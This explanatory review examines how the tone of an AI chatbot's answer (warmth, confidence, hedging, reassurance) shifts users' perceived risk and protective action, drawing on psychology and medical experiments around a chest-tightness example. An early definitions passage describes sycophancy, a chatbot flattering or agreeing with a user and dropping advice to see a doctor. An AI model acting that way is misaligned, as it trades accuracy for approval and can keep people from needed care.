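# How the tone of an AI's answer changes users' sense of risk when the facts stay the same

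## What tone and risk perception are, and how to separate tone from facts

People now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT about medical symptoms, savings and storms. The content of an answer is its facts and advice, and its tone is how it presents them. The same content can sound friendly or flat, confident or hesitant. Researchers in psychology, medicine and computer science have studied whether tone alone changes how dangerous a situation seems to the person asking and what that person does next. Their results conflict, partly because they do not all define "tone" or "risk" the same way.

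Take a constructed case. A user with no history of heart disease writes that yesterday morning, on the stairs, they felt a tightness across the chest. It stopped after a few minutes' rest and has not come back. A plain answer might run:

> Tightness that comes on with effort and stops with rest can be a sign of heart trouble. It can also come from a strained muscle, heartburn or anxiety. See a doctor today. If the pain returns and does not stop after a few minutes' rest, call 999.

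Three other answers keep those four sentences word for word and add something around them:

- A warm answer opens with "Hello, and thank you for asking about this. I'm sorry you had such a rotten morning" and closes with a heart emoji.
- A confident answer opens with "I can give you a definite answer here" and closes with "That is the right course, without question."
- A reassuring answer opens with "There is no need to panic" and closes with "You're in good hands."

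The advice follows British practice. The British Heart Foundation's *Chest pain* page tells people in this position to get an urgent doctor's appointment, and to call 999 if rest does not stop the pain. NICE's guideline for clinicians, *Recent-onset chest pain of suspected cardiac origin* (2010), recommends same-day assessment when they suspect a heart attack or a related condition and the last episode was 12 to 72 hours ago.

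Tone has several parts that a writer can vary separately. Warmth is wording that signals friendliness and good intentions, such as empathy, praise or an informal register. Expressed confidence is how sure the wording sounds, whether or not the speaker is likely to be right. A hedge, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but", signals doubt. Reassurance is wording meant to lower worry. Politeness is also part of tone. Human-likeness is a broader idea that covers how much a system seems like a person to its user, through its name, picture and voice as well as its style.

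Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It is often warmly worded, but it can change an answer's content as well as its tone. For example, a chatbot that drops "see a doctor today" because the user would rather not go has changed its advice.

### Risk perception and protective action

Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, together with the worry it causes. The worry doesn't always match the judgement. Most people would put their chance of a brain tumour very low, as *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* points out, but some of them still fear one.

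Psychologists have not always treated worry as part of risk perception. Early models of health behaviour dealt mostly with beliefs about severity and susceptibility, according to Meier and Song (2025) in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*. A recent questionnaire has 13 items on four dimensions: exposure (how likely the hazard is to occur), susceptibility (how likely it is to do harm if it occurs), severity, and feelings such as worry. For the user with the tight chest, exposure is roughly the chance that the heart is the cause, and susceptibility is the chance that a heart problem would then do damage.

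The order of questions can change how people rate a risk. Meier and Song asked 1,352 people about probability, severity and worry in different orders. When the probability questions came first, ratings of severity and worry moved towards the probability ratings. The probability ratings were stable in either order. Ratings of overall risk also moved towards the answers to the detailed questions that came before. So a small difference in reported worry between two tones means little unless both groups answered the same questions in the same order.

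Protective action is a step that reduces possible harm, such as seeing a doctor, leaving a flood plain, or checking a claim before acting on it. Several meta-analyses have found that risk perception predicts health intentions and behaviour only modestly. In *Analysis of the components of cancer risk perception*, a British study, people's numerical estimates of their risk had no significant link with their intention to change their habits. Their feelings and more reflective judgements were linked with intention, but even these had no robust link with actual change. A tone that calms users may not stop them from seeing a doctor, so researchers who want to know whether it does have to measure whether users go.

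### The danger in the situation and the danger in the advice

Somebody who asks an AI for help may face two kinds of risk. Hazard risk is the danger in the user's own situation, such as a symptom, a flood or an investment they already hold. Advice risk is the danger of following the AI's advice. In the chest-tightness case, the hazard risk is a heart problem, and the advice risk of seeing a doctor today is little more than losing a morning.

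Researchers often measure only one kind of perceived risk. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a simulated AI adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a human name or a code number, a photograph or a picture of a computer, and a chatty or a mechanical style. Participants then rated advice risk, meaning how risky it would be to follow the recommendation, on a single seven-point item. This was the natural risk to ask about here, since participants faced no investment loss until they took the advice.

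In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 participants read an expert assessment of the risks of a flood-barrier project in a fictional city, then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated. The researchers recorded how far confidence in the experts fell and whether participants still approved the experts' risk budget. Participants did not rate how likely a failure was or how bad it would be.

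A finding about advice risk can't be assumed to hold for risk in general, because the direction can reverse. Suppose a warm voice makes users feel safer about following a chatbot's advice. If the chatbot tells them to see a doctor today, users who accept the advice also accept that their symptom might be serious, so the hazard may seem larger. If it tells them to rest and see how they feel next week, the same trust makes the hazard seem smaller. Reliance, meaning acting on the AI's advice, increases in both cases, but it is overreliance only when the advice is wrong.

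A soothing tone might also lower worry directly, whatever the advice. A user could then accept the advice to "see a doctor today" but feel less urgency about going. Psychological theories disagree about which effect should be stronger.

### Where tone turns into content

To isolate tone, an experimenter needs content-matched answers, which give the same facts, probabilities and recommendations and differ only in tone. The tone effect is the difference in risk perception or protective action between users who see different versions. Such answers are hard to write, and hedges are the clearest example of the difficulty.

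In *Hedging in discourse*, van Elswyk argues that hedging changes how confidently a speaker states something without changing what is stated, which seems to make it a matter of tone. He also shows that the same word can be a hedge or part of the content, depending on the question. If someone asks which plant wilted and hears "probably the monstera," the answer is the monstera and "probably" softens it. If they ask whether the monstera *might* have wilted and hear "yes, it might have," the word "might" is part of the answer. This matters for risk because people who ask about danger are very often asking how likely it is. A user with a tight chest who asks "What is this?" may get a hedged answer, but if the user asks "How likely is it that this is my heart?", "probably not" is a factual claim.

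Readers turn even first-person hedges into probabilities. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered the probabilities that people in earlier studies attached to 115 expressions. "I know it's" was rated at 0.90, "probable" at 0.68, "I think it's" at 0.63 and "I'm not sure, but it may be" at 0.53. So if a chatbot writes "I think it's a strained muscle" instead of "I know it's a strained muscle", a typical reader would put the chance of some other cause, including a heart problem, at 37 per cent instead of 10. That difference is hard to dismiss as a matter of style, although the figures are rough. Duan and colleagues pooled studies that used different methods, and the first-person phrases rest on 96 ratings each.

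"Possible" is even more ambiguous. In the benchmark used in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), people put it at about 37 per cent on average, but some took it to mean near zero and others near 50. The 19 language models tested in the paper averaged about 51 per cent. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports from earlier experiments that people also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common or when its consequences are severe. For chest pain, these two effects work against each other, since strained muscles are common and heart attacks are severe.

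Calibration is the agreement between a stated or perceived likelihood and how often the event happens. A reader can badly misjudge a likelihood even when the one the chatbot states is exactly right.

A "neutral" condition is useful as a point of comparison, but it still has a tone. On van Elswyk's account, a bare statement signals by default that the speaker knows it to be true, so the plain answer about the tight chest already sounds fairly confident even without hedges. A supposedly neutral answer can also convey warmth. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment rated the neutral assistant's warmth at 4.49 out of 7, above the midpoint.

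Reassurance can also be hard to separate into tone and fact. *Art and Science of Providing Reassurance* (Hutchinson, White-Manigault and Frank, 2026), a commentary for family doctors, distinguishes affective reassurance, which works through empathy and rapport, from cognitive reassurance, which works through explanation and advice. Only the affective kind is tone, but a single sentence can provide both. The NHS's *Chest pain* page opens with the statement that most chest pain "is not a sign of anything serious", which calms people by giving them a fact. "There is no need to worry" looks more like pure comfort, but it is also close to a factual claim because it implies that the harm is unlikely or would be mild. It therefore nearly contradicts "see a doctor today" when the two appear together. "There is no need to panic" is safer because panic doesn't help even during a heart attack, though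 readers may not notice the difference.

When an AI rewrites an answer in a warmer tone, it usually also makes the answer longer and moves the frightening sentence. Yazan and colleagues tried to prevent such accidental changes by fixing the arguments, using the same template for every answer and confining warmth to greetings, praise and emoji. The warm answers were still easier to read than the neutral ones. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the effect of warmth alone on confidence in the experts was no longer significant, and they say their data cannot separate the effect of warmth from those of length and readability.

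Kinds of wording fall, then, into a rough order, from those that leave the content nearly untouched to those that are nearly all content.

| Kind of wording | In the chest-tightness case | What it can do to the content |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking voice, greetings, emoji | "Hello", a heart emoji | Very little, unless the voice itself sounds alarmed |
| Thanks, praise, politeness | "Thank you for asking about this" | Hints that the question was worth asking |
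| Empathy | "That sounds frightening" | Grants that there was something to be frightened of |
| Order, length, emphasis | Heartburn first, the heart last | Same facts, different weight |
| Reassurance | "There is no need to worry" | Implies that the harm is unlikely or mild |
| First-person certainty | "I'm sure it's", "I think it's" | Readers convert it into a probability |
| Probability words | "probably", "unlikely" | States the likelihood outright |

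The middle of this order is debatable, but the ends are clearer, and they matter for interpreting the evidence. An experimenter who adds emoji is testing tone. Replacing "unlikely" with "possible" changes a fact as well as the tone, so the changed fact may be the cause of any effect.

### What an experiment can show

Most of the useful evidence comes from randomised experiments, in which chance decides which version of an answer each participant sees. Without randomisation, comparisons can mislead, because people who choose a friendly chatbot may be calmer, younger or healthier than people who choose a terse one, and any of these differences could explain why they see less danger. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a difference in perceived risk that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the version they saw.

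Randomisation shows the effect of a version as a whole but cannot identify which feature caused it, which is why the readability of Yazan and colleagues' warm answers matters. It also measures an average effect, so a reassuring tone that led anxious users to see a doctor and stoical ones to stay at home could appear to have no effect.

Researchers who want to know why a version had its effect often turn to mediation analysis. They choose something that might lie between cause and outcome, called the mediator, and split the total association into a part that runs through the mediator and a part that does not. Reani and colleagues' figures show the arithmetic. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with 0.218 points more trust in the adviser's competence, and each extra point of that trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Multiplied together, these give the indirect effect:

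0.218 × (−0.320) ≈ −0.070

At any given level of trust, each point of human-likeness went with 0.154 points *more* perceived risk. The path through trust ran the other way, at −0.070, so the total is 0.154 − 0.070 = +0.084. Participants who found the adviser more human-like therefore saw slightly more risk overall. "Human-likeness lowers perceived risk through trust" and "human-likeness goes with higher perceived risk" are both fair descriptions of these numbers, but each is incomplete without the other.

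Causation is also uncertain. Reani and colleagues randomly assigned the adviser's name, picture and style, but not how human each participant found the adviser or how much they trusted it. People who readily see a person in a machine may also be more trusting, in which case the analysis would find a link that no redesign of the chatbot could reproduce. The assigned cues made no detectable difference to trust, and Reani and colleagues grant that their results "suggest but do not prove" that trust reduces perceived risk. Yazan and colleagues have a similar problem because they asked about trust only after participants had decided, and the decision could have affected the answers.

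Null results are the easiest to misread, because a result that is not statistically significant does not show that the effect is absent. By convention, a result is significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than one time in twenty when there is no real effect. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it.

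Suppose 200 people with a tight chest read a plain answer and another 200 read a reassuring one. In the plain group, 80 per cent see a doctor, compared with 75 per cent in the reassured group. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 3 percentage points more people seeing a doctor after the reassuring answer to 13 points fewer. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that the reassuring tone keeps 13 in every 100 people from seeing a doctor, which would be a dangerous effect.

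To argue that an effect is negligible, researchers have to say in advance what counts as negligible. In the standard procedure, which Lakens (2017) sets out in *Equivalence Tests*, they choose the smallest effect that would matter, say five percentage points in either direction. They then test separately whether the data rule out a drop of at least that size and a rise of at least that size. If the data rule out both, the true difference is very probably too small to matter. With four in five people seeing a doctor and no real difference between the voices, an experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out both. Yazan and colleagues, who found no detectable effect of warmth on decisions, had about 100 people in each of their four groups.

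## Psychological theories and their conflicting predictions

The main psychological theories of risk describe how people feel about a danger, how they judge an adviser, and whether they think they can cope. None is about chatbots and few deal with tone directly, so to predict the effect of tone, a researcher has to assume which of these responses a warm or confident voice changes. Much of the disagreement between predictions comes from that assumption. The predictions below are for the chest-tightness answer, where the danger may be real and "see a doctor today" is the right advice.

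### Feelings about the danger

People tend to rate the things they like as both safe and useful, and the things they dislike as both dangerous and useless. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) explains this as a mental shortcut. It proposes that a person's image of something, such as nuclear power, is tagged with good and bad feelings. When asked about its risks or benefits, the person consults this whole "affective pool" and answers from the overall feeling, which is easier than weighing pros and cons. Because both answers come from the same feeling, a more favorable feeling would lower the perceived risk and raise the perceived benefit.

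Finucane and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In one, 54 students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars and chemical plants, and some students had only about five seconds per rating. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. That fits the idea that hurried people rely more on feeling, though the difference was only borderline significant. In the other experiment, students read a short passage about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. After a passage on the good safety record of nuclear power, its average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10. Its average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not discuss benefits. Individual responses were less consistent than these averages. When a passage shifted the intended rating, the other rating moved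 as predicted 45 per cent of the time and in the opposite direction 23 per cent of the time. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports replicating the overall pattern in two larger studies.

Applying the affect heuristic to tone requires an extra step. Finucane and colleagues changed what people knew about the hazard, whereas a friendly greeting changes how users feel about the chatbot. For a heart emoji to make chest pain seem less dangerous, the good feeling has to spread from the chatbot to the symptom. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment by Johnson and Tversky in which feelings did spread in this way. People who had read sad newspaper stories gave higher estimates for causes of death such as floods and disease. But the paper also cites work by Schwarz and Clore showing that a feeling loses some or all of its influence once people attribute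 it to something irrelevant. A user who thinks "what a friendly chatbot" has made that attribution, and emoji make the friendliness hard to miss. The affect heuristic therefore predicts that warmth will lower perceived danger mainly when users don't notice where their good mood came from.

The prediction for advice risk is firmer, because there the user is judging the thing they like. In this case it is also the opposite prediction, that the user will be more likely to see the doctor.

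Loewenstein and colleagues' own theory gives feelings a more independent role. Most theories of choice assume that people work out how likely and how bad each outcome is, combine the two and act on the result. Such theories can account for regret that a person expects to feel later, but less easily for dread that the person feels now. Dread depends on past experience and on how vivid and immediate a danger is, and hardly at all on probability. It can therefore conflict with a person's considered judgement, and Loewenstein and colleagues argue that in such cases dread often determines what the person does.

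Loewenstein and colleagues draw some of their evidence from a card game that Bechara and colleagues ran with patients who had damage to the prefrontal cortex. Two of the four decks paid $100 a card but had occasional losses large enough to make them lose money overall, while the other two paid $50. The patients understood the game and wanted to win, but they went back to the losing decks sooner than other players and often went bankrupt. They also lacked the stress response that other players' skin showed before they drew from a risky deck. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the damage may have impaired other abilities too, so the game doesn't prove that missing fear caused the bad choices.

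Under this theory, a user could read "There is no need to panic", still put the chance of heart trouble at one in ten, and stay at home. An experiment that asked only about likelihood would miss this effect of tone. The British cancer study is consistent with this, since it linked people's intentions to their feelings but not to their numerical estimates. However, a calmer tone could help someone who is already terrified, because fear also "immobilizes us when we have greatest need for strength", as Loewenstein and colleagues put it.

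### Judgements of the adviser

Users who can't tell how much a chatbot knows about chest pain may judge by how sure it sounds. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested whether people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated and the other's were too extreme. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. In the last two, confidence also affected how much they thought an adviser knew, and in the third it affected how many correct calls they thought the adviser had made. Price and Stone called this a confidence heuristic.

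Trusting a confident speaker makes sense when the speaker and listener share interests. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, argue that people are confident when they know they are right, and that their confidence persuades others. They tested this on pairs of participants who had money at stake and a common interest in the right answer. To the researchers' surprise, the effect was as strong over instant messaging as face to face, according to The Conversation's *Confused about who to believe when information clashes*. Since text has no eye contact or tone of voice, much of the confidence must have come through the wording. A chatbot's confidence is a weaker sign that it is right, because a developer can instruct the model to sound sure regardless of how reliable its answers are.

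The confidence heuristic predicts that users will believe a confident answer more, whatever it advises. A confident version of the chest answer should therefore make heart trouble seem a more serious possibility and send more people to the doctor. The heuristic also predicts that users will check a confident answer less. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) let participants pay to find out how accurate their adviser was. Thirty-five per cent of those with a confident adviser paid at least once, compared with 53 per cent of those with an unconfident one.

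The rival calibration hypothesis holds that people trust confident advisers only until they learn the advice was wrong, and then judge them more harshly than less confident advisers. Sah and colleagues found support for both views. When participants saw free feedback, they gave their lowest credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. When they saw none, they favored confident advisers. Someone asking a chatbot about chest pain for the first time also has no feedback, since they have to decide what to do before they learn whether the answer was right.

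It is less clear who is most influenced by an adviser's confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was very certain. But Price and Stone's third experiment hinted that people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy thinking hard, leaned *more* than others towards the overconfident adviser. The two results may be compatible, because enjoying thought is not quite the same trait as being reflective.

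Warmth instead concerns the adviser's intentions. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) argue that people who meet a stranger or another group want to know what the others intend towards them (warmth) and whether they can carry it out (competence). People judge the two separately, so stereotypes are often mixed. In the United States, for example, elderly people are stereotyped as warm but incompetent, and career women as competent but cold. This theory, known as the stereotype content model, is about groups of people, but researchers on human-computer interaction have since applied it to machines.

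Theories of trust make a similar distinction. *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995), a study of 194 managers and professionals, separated trust based on a colleague's reliability from trust based on mutual care and concern. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) divided trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. For an AI adviser, the useful distinction is between trust in its competence and trust in its goodwill. The two may be hard to measure separately with questionnaires. Legood and colleagues concluded in a 2023 review that researchers should stop using McAllister's scale for care-based trust because it does not capture the distinction well. Psych Safety's page on McAllister's paper summarises the review.

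A friendly greeting should raise trust in a chatbot's goodwill, but this may not change perceived risk. A user may believe that the chatbot is on their side and still doubt that it can tell angina from heartburn. Reani and colleagues predicted that trust in an adviser's competence would make its advice seem less risky. They did not predict whether trust based on feeling would raise or lower perceived risk, because earlier research gave no clear answer.

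Warmth may even add to that doubt. In *An advantage of appearing mean or lazy*, Kervyn, Bergsieker and colleagues (2016) gave 80 students a list of five traits describing a man, "MD". Every list included "industrious", along with either warm, good-natured, sociable and humorous, or cold, disagreeable, unsociable and irritable. Students rated the cold MD's competence at 6.70 out of 9 and the warm MD's at 6.13. The researchers suggest that readers silently compare the man with other people, and that an extreme level of warmth or competence prompts a contrasting judgment of the other. They call this compensation. They also describe an "innuendo effect", in which people who hear only that someone is very nice infer that the person is less able. Greetings and praise from a chatbot might likewise make it seem less able. Reani and colleagues add that informal phrasing can look unprofessional in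 a field like finance.

There are two reasons to doubt that this carries over to chatbots. First, according to In-Mind's *Social Judgment*, people who find an individual warm usually think that individual competent too (the halo effect), and the trade-off appears when they judge whole groups. Much may therefore depend on whether users treat a chatbot as an individual or as one more machine. Second, Kervyn and colleagues compared a pleasant man with a thoroughly unpleasant one. A plain chatbot answer is not disagreeable or irritable, so adding warmth to it is a much smaller change, and any loss of perceived competence should be smaller too. However, the flood-barrier experiment, where warmth on its own made the assistant less persuasive, is consistent with compensation.

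### Threat, coping and pressure

A frightened user who trusts the chatbot may still do nothing, if they don't believe that anything they do will help. The American psychologist Ronald Rogers built this into protection motivation theory, which he published in 1975 and revised in 1983. In the revised version, people make two appraisals:

threat appraisal = (severity + vulnerability) − rewards of carrying on as before

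coping appraisal = (response efficacy + self-efficacy) − costs of acting

Response efficacy is the belief that the protective step works, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. For the user with the tight chest, the reward of carrying on is an undisturbed day, and the drawbacks of acting include embarrassment if the problem is only heartburn. Motivation to act depends on how people judge both the threat and their ability to cope with it. If they see no way of coping, making the threat sound worse adds little motivation and may backfire.

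In Kim Witte's extended parallel process model (1992), the appraisals happen in order. People first consider the threat, and if it seems trivial they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether they can deal with it. If they think they can, they try to control the danger, for example by ringing the surgery. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the problem or dismissing the warning as scaremongering.

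Neither theory covers warmth, so the prediction depends on which appraisal a calm tone changes. If it makes the next step feel manageable without making the threat seem smaller, more people should act. If it makes the threat seem trivial, users won't go on to consider what to do. "There is no need to panic" could plausibly have either effect. The model also implies that a calm tone makes people more likely to act if they were already very frightened, and less likely if they were barely worried.

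Encouragement can also add information, such as how to get help in "One phone call is all it takes." Witte's model is hard to refute once the results are in, because it gives no numerical threshold at which fear exceeds the sense of being able to cope. A researcher who finds that calm wording reduced action can always say that the threat was too low. To test the model fairly, researchers need to measure how users appraise both the threat and their ability to cope, and predict beforehand which users will respond in which way.

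The tone of an answer can also provoke resistance. Jack Brehm proposed in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966) that when someone threatens to take away a choice people regard as their own, they feel an urge to win it back, and the urge is stronger when the choice matters more to them. They may do the forbidden thing, want it more, or turn against the person who pushed. A stubborn user might therefore stay home if told "You must see a doctor today" but go if told "See a doctor today."

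Commands provoke reactance more than certainty does. "I'm sure a doctor should look at this" is confident but leaves the decision with the user. "That is the right course, without question", the closing line of the confident answer, comes closer to taking the decision away. The theory doesn't directly address perceived risk, although someone who resents advice has a motive to decide that the danger was exaggerated. Users may also feel less pressured by software, which can't make them do anything, than by a doctor or a spouse.

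### Telling the theories apart

Several theories predict that users will be less likely to act, but for different reasons, so an experiment that recorded only whether users saw a doctor would do little to show which theory is right. Researchers would also need to ask users how likely the harm seemed, how worried they were, how competent they found the chatbot, whether they felt able to act and whether they felt pressured. The table compares each tone with the plain version of the chest-tightness answer.

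| Theory | Tone | Perceived danger | Seeing a doctor | Disagrees with | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affect heuristic (feeling spreads to the symptom) | Warm or reassuring | Lower, including judged likelihood | Less | Threat-and-coping theories, on action | Judged likelihood falls, mostly among users who don't notice the warmth |
| Risk as feelings | Reassuring | Less worry, though judged likelihood may hold | Less | Affect heuristic, on likelihood | Worry and action fall while judged likelihood stays put |
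| Confidence heuristic | Confident | Higher, because users believe the warning | More, with less checking | Reactance, on action | Users credit the chatbot with more knowledge, and more of them go |
| Halo effect | Warm | Higher, for the same reason | More | Compensation, on both | Rated competence rises with warmth |
| Compensation | Warm | Lower, because users doubt the warning | Less | Halo effect, on both | Rated competence falls as warmth rises |
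| Protection motivation and extended parallel process | Calm and supportive | Unchanged, if support affects only coping | More | Affect heuristic and risk as feelings, on action | Frightened users feel more able to act, and more of them go |
| Reactance | Commanding | Unchanged or lower | Less | Confidence heuristic, on action | "You must" reduces action, but "I'm sure" does not |

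## Experiments with doctors, human advisers and public warnings

Researchers were testing how the tone of doctors, forecasters and health campaigns affects people long before anyone could ask a chatbot about their health. Their experiments bear on most of the theories above, but few varied the tone while keeping the facts the same. Those that came closest mostly measured people's opinions of the speaker or the news and seldom tracked what people did afterwards.

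### Positive consultations

The best-known medical trial is also one of the least rigorous. In *General practice consultations* (1987), the family doctor K. B. Thomas reported on 200 patients who had symptoms but no abnormal physical signs and no definite diagnosis. He randomly assigned each patient to a "positive" or a "negative" consultation, with or without treatment. Two weeks later, 64 per cent of the patients who had a positive consultation had got better, compared with 39 per cent of those who had a negative one. Treatment made almost no difference: 53 per cent of treated patients got better, compared with 50 per cent of untreated patients.

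A gap of 25 percentage points is very large for a change of manner, but Thomas also changed what he told patients about their illness and its likely course. In a positive consultation he gave a firm diagnosis and said the patient would be better in a few days. In a negative one he said he could not be certain what was wrong. He conducted both kinds of consultation himself and knew which was which, so he may also have unintentionally treated the two groups differently in other ways.

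Later evidence is more modest. Leibowitz, Hardebeck and colleagues (2018), in *Physician Assurance Reduces Patient Symptoms in US Adults*, cite a randomised trial by Knipschild and Arntz in which a positive consultation had no significant effect on pain patients. *Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (2018), a meta-analysis of 28 trials with about 6,000 patients, found that raising patients' expectations improved psychological outcomes, mostly pain, by 0.43 standard deviations and physical outcomes by 0.18. (By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.) More empathic consultations improved pain, anxiety and satisfaction by 0.18. Raising an expectation usually means telling patients something about their future, which is content, whereas empathy is closer to tone. The larger figure for expectations suggests that content may matter more than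 tone, but the two sets of results come from different trials with different patients.

Leibowitz and colleagues tested whether a single sentence of reassurance affects how itchy people feel. A healthcare provider pricked the forearms of 76 healthy volunteers with histamine, which raises an itchy bump, and examined the reaction a few minutes later. The provider then told about half of them that the reaction would start to diminish and the irritation would go away, and said nothing about this to the rest. Nine minutes after the prick, the reassured volunteers rated their itch at 20.2 on average and the others at 28.7, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations. By minute 15 the gap had shrunk to about five points and was no longer statistically significant.

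One sentence of reassurance reduced itching, which is a real benefit. But the sentence also predicted what would happen to the rash, so it changed more than the tone. The comparison group heard no reassurance, and a provider who inspects a rash and says nothing may worry people, so part of the difference could come from the silence. Leibowitz and colleagues also chose a reaction that they knew would fade. Discomfort from chest tightness helps prompt people to see a doctor, so an answer that made it feel milder could do harm even while it brought relief.

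Reassurance may also work less well on the people who seem to need it most. *Raising positive expectations helps patients with minor ailments*, an observational study of family doctors, found that patients generally seemed to benefit when the doctor was both clear and optimistic, but those who felt low when they came in appeared less affected. The doctors' manner was not randomly assigned, so this finding still needs to be tested in an experiment.

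### Warmth and competence in the consulting room

Trials that try to improve consultations usually change many things at once. Howe, Leibowitz and Crum (2019), in *When Your Doctor "Gets It" and "Gets You"*, review several that improved patients' response to a placebo. In one, 262 people with irritable bowel syndrome had sham acupuncture from a practitioner who was either warm and confident or barely spoke to them. In another, 117 people with chronic back pain had real or sham electrical therapy. The friendlier consultation helped in both trials, but it also took longer (about 30 minutes instead of 5 in the back-pain trial), so patients may have responded to the attention and not to the warmth.

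A third trial, with 122 healthy volunteers, used a placebo cream and measured how long they could keep a hand in ice water. A richer, more theatrical consultation increased their tolerance, but only among "placebo responders". The researchers had defined these as people whose tolerance rose by at least 30 per cent after the cream, so the finding is partly circular.

Howe and other colleagues avoided some of these problems in a 2017 experiment. According to the 2019 review, it was the only one to date that had varied warmth and competence independently. Its 164 healthy volunteers had a histamine skin prick, and then a provider applied an inert cream. She told some volunteers that the cream would stop the reaction and others that it would enhance it, using a script quoted in *Placebo and the law of identification*.

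The provider acted either warm or cold and either competent or incompetent, in all four combinations. To seem warm, she introduced herself, used the volunteer's name and sat closer, in a room with posters of appealing images such as a red panda. To seem competent, she spoke confidently in a tidy room and made no mistakes. To seem incompetent, she used filler words and put the blood-pressure cuff on upside down. All four versions took the same amount of time.

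The provider's manner changed how much her words about the cream mattered. When she was warm and competent, the bumps shrank more in volunteers who expected the cream to help than in those who expected it to make things worse. When she was cold and incompetent, the bumps grew at the same rate whatever she had said. When she was only warm or only competent, the result was in between, and it was the same for either quality. Politeness towards the provider can't explain these results, because the outcome was the size of the bumps, measured by an assistant who didn't know which group each volunteer was in.

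This supports the earlier point that the effect of a tone depends on the message it accompanies. However, *The placebo effect is amplified when doctors appear likeable and competent* (Jarrett, 2017) reports that warmth and competence strengthened the effect of good news about the cream but showed no sign of strengthening the effect of bad news. If the same held for chatbots, a warm tone would make "this will probably pass" more convincing but not "see a doctor today", which would be worrying. The evidence for this difference is thin, because there were roughly 20 volunteers for each combination of manner and message, too few to show that an effect is absent. Some of the study's cues, such as an upside-down blood-pressure cuff, also have no counterpart in a chatbot's wording.

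### Good news, bad news and the same odds

Patients can mistake a doctor's good news for kindness. In *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015) showed 100 people with advanced cancer two four-minute videos in random order. In both, an actor playing a doctor made five empathic statements to a patient and used the same body language. In one, the doctor explained that no treatment options remained. In the other, he added vague remarks about possible future treatments, including more treatment if the patient grew stronger.

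Viewers found the more optimistic doctor more compassionate. On a compassion scale from 0 (best) to 50 (worst), the median score for the first video was 19 for the more optimistic message and 26 for the less optimistic one, a difference of about 0.54 standard deviations. Fifty-seven of the 100 viewers preferred the doctor with the more optimistic message.

The study held the doctors' manner fixed and changed the facts, which is the reverse of a test of tone, but it exposes a problem with a common check in tone experiments. Researchers often ask participants how warm an answer was, to confirm that the warm version worked as intended. Tanco and colleagues show that people also rate warmth higher when the news is better, so researchers can't use a high rating to prove that only the tone changed. The order of the videos mattered just as much. Whatever the message, the median score was 14 for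 the second doctor that patients saw and 23 for the first.

Forth, Hammerle and colleagues (2024) matched the content much more closely in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents*. They recruited 220 parents of children born very preterm, on average about six years earlier. The parents watched actors play a doctor telling a couple that their newborn had suffered a severe bleed in the brain. In both versions, the baby had a 50 per cent chance of survival and, if it survived, a 50 per cent chance of impairment. The optimistic doctor described the chances of surviving and of avoiding impairment, while the pessimistic doctor described the risks of death and of impaired survival. The doctor's expression and body language also changed to match the message.

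Nearly nine in ten parents preferred the hopeful version. The researchers compared most other reactions when parents had seen only the first video. Parents who saw the hopeful doctor first rated the favourability of the baby's prognosis at 3.23 out of 7, against 2.48 for those who saw the grim one. They were also more optimistic about survival, at 4.42 against 3.64. Each gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, a substantial difference given that the odds were the same in both videos. Ratings of the doctor's compassion differed far more, at 34.5 out of 50 for the hopeful doctor and 14.9 for the grim one.

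The odds of recalling the survival figure correctly were four times as high for parents who saw the hopeful version as for those who saw the grim one. Anxiety, on a scale from 5 to 20, rose from about 7.5 to just over 13 in both groups. It fell only when parents saw the hopeful doctor after the grim one.

This result fits poorly with the risk-as-feelings account, which predicts that a soothing tone will reduce worry first and may not change the judged likelihood. Parents saw the outlook as better, but their anxiety did not change. The affect heuristic fits somewhat better because parents also felt more hopeful, though a rating of "optimism" is itself partly a measure of feeling.

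Forth and colleagues provide the best evidence from medicine that tone can change perceived risk when the facts stay the same, but their study has limits. All the parents had a child who survived, which may have made hope more believable to them than it would be to others. Wording and demeanour changed together, so the study can't show how large the effect of a written version would be. Parents given the hopeful version also felt better prepared to take part in decisions, but they had no decision to make in the study.

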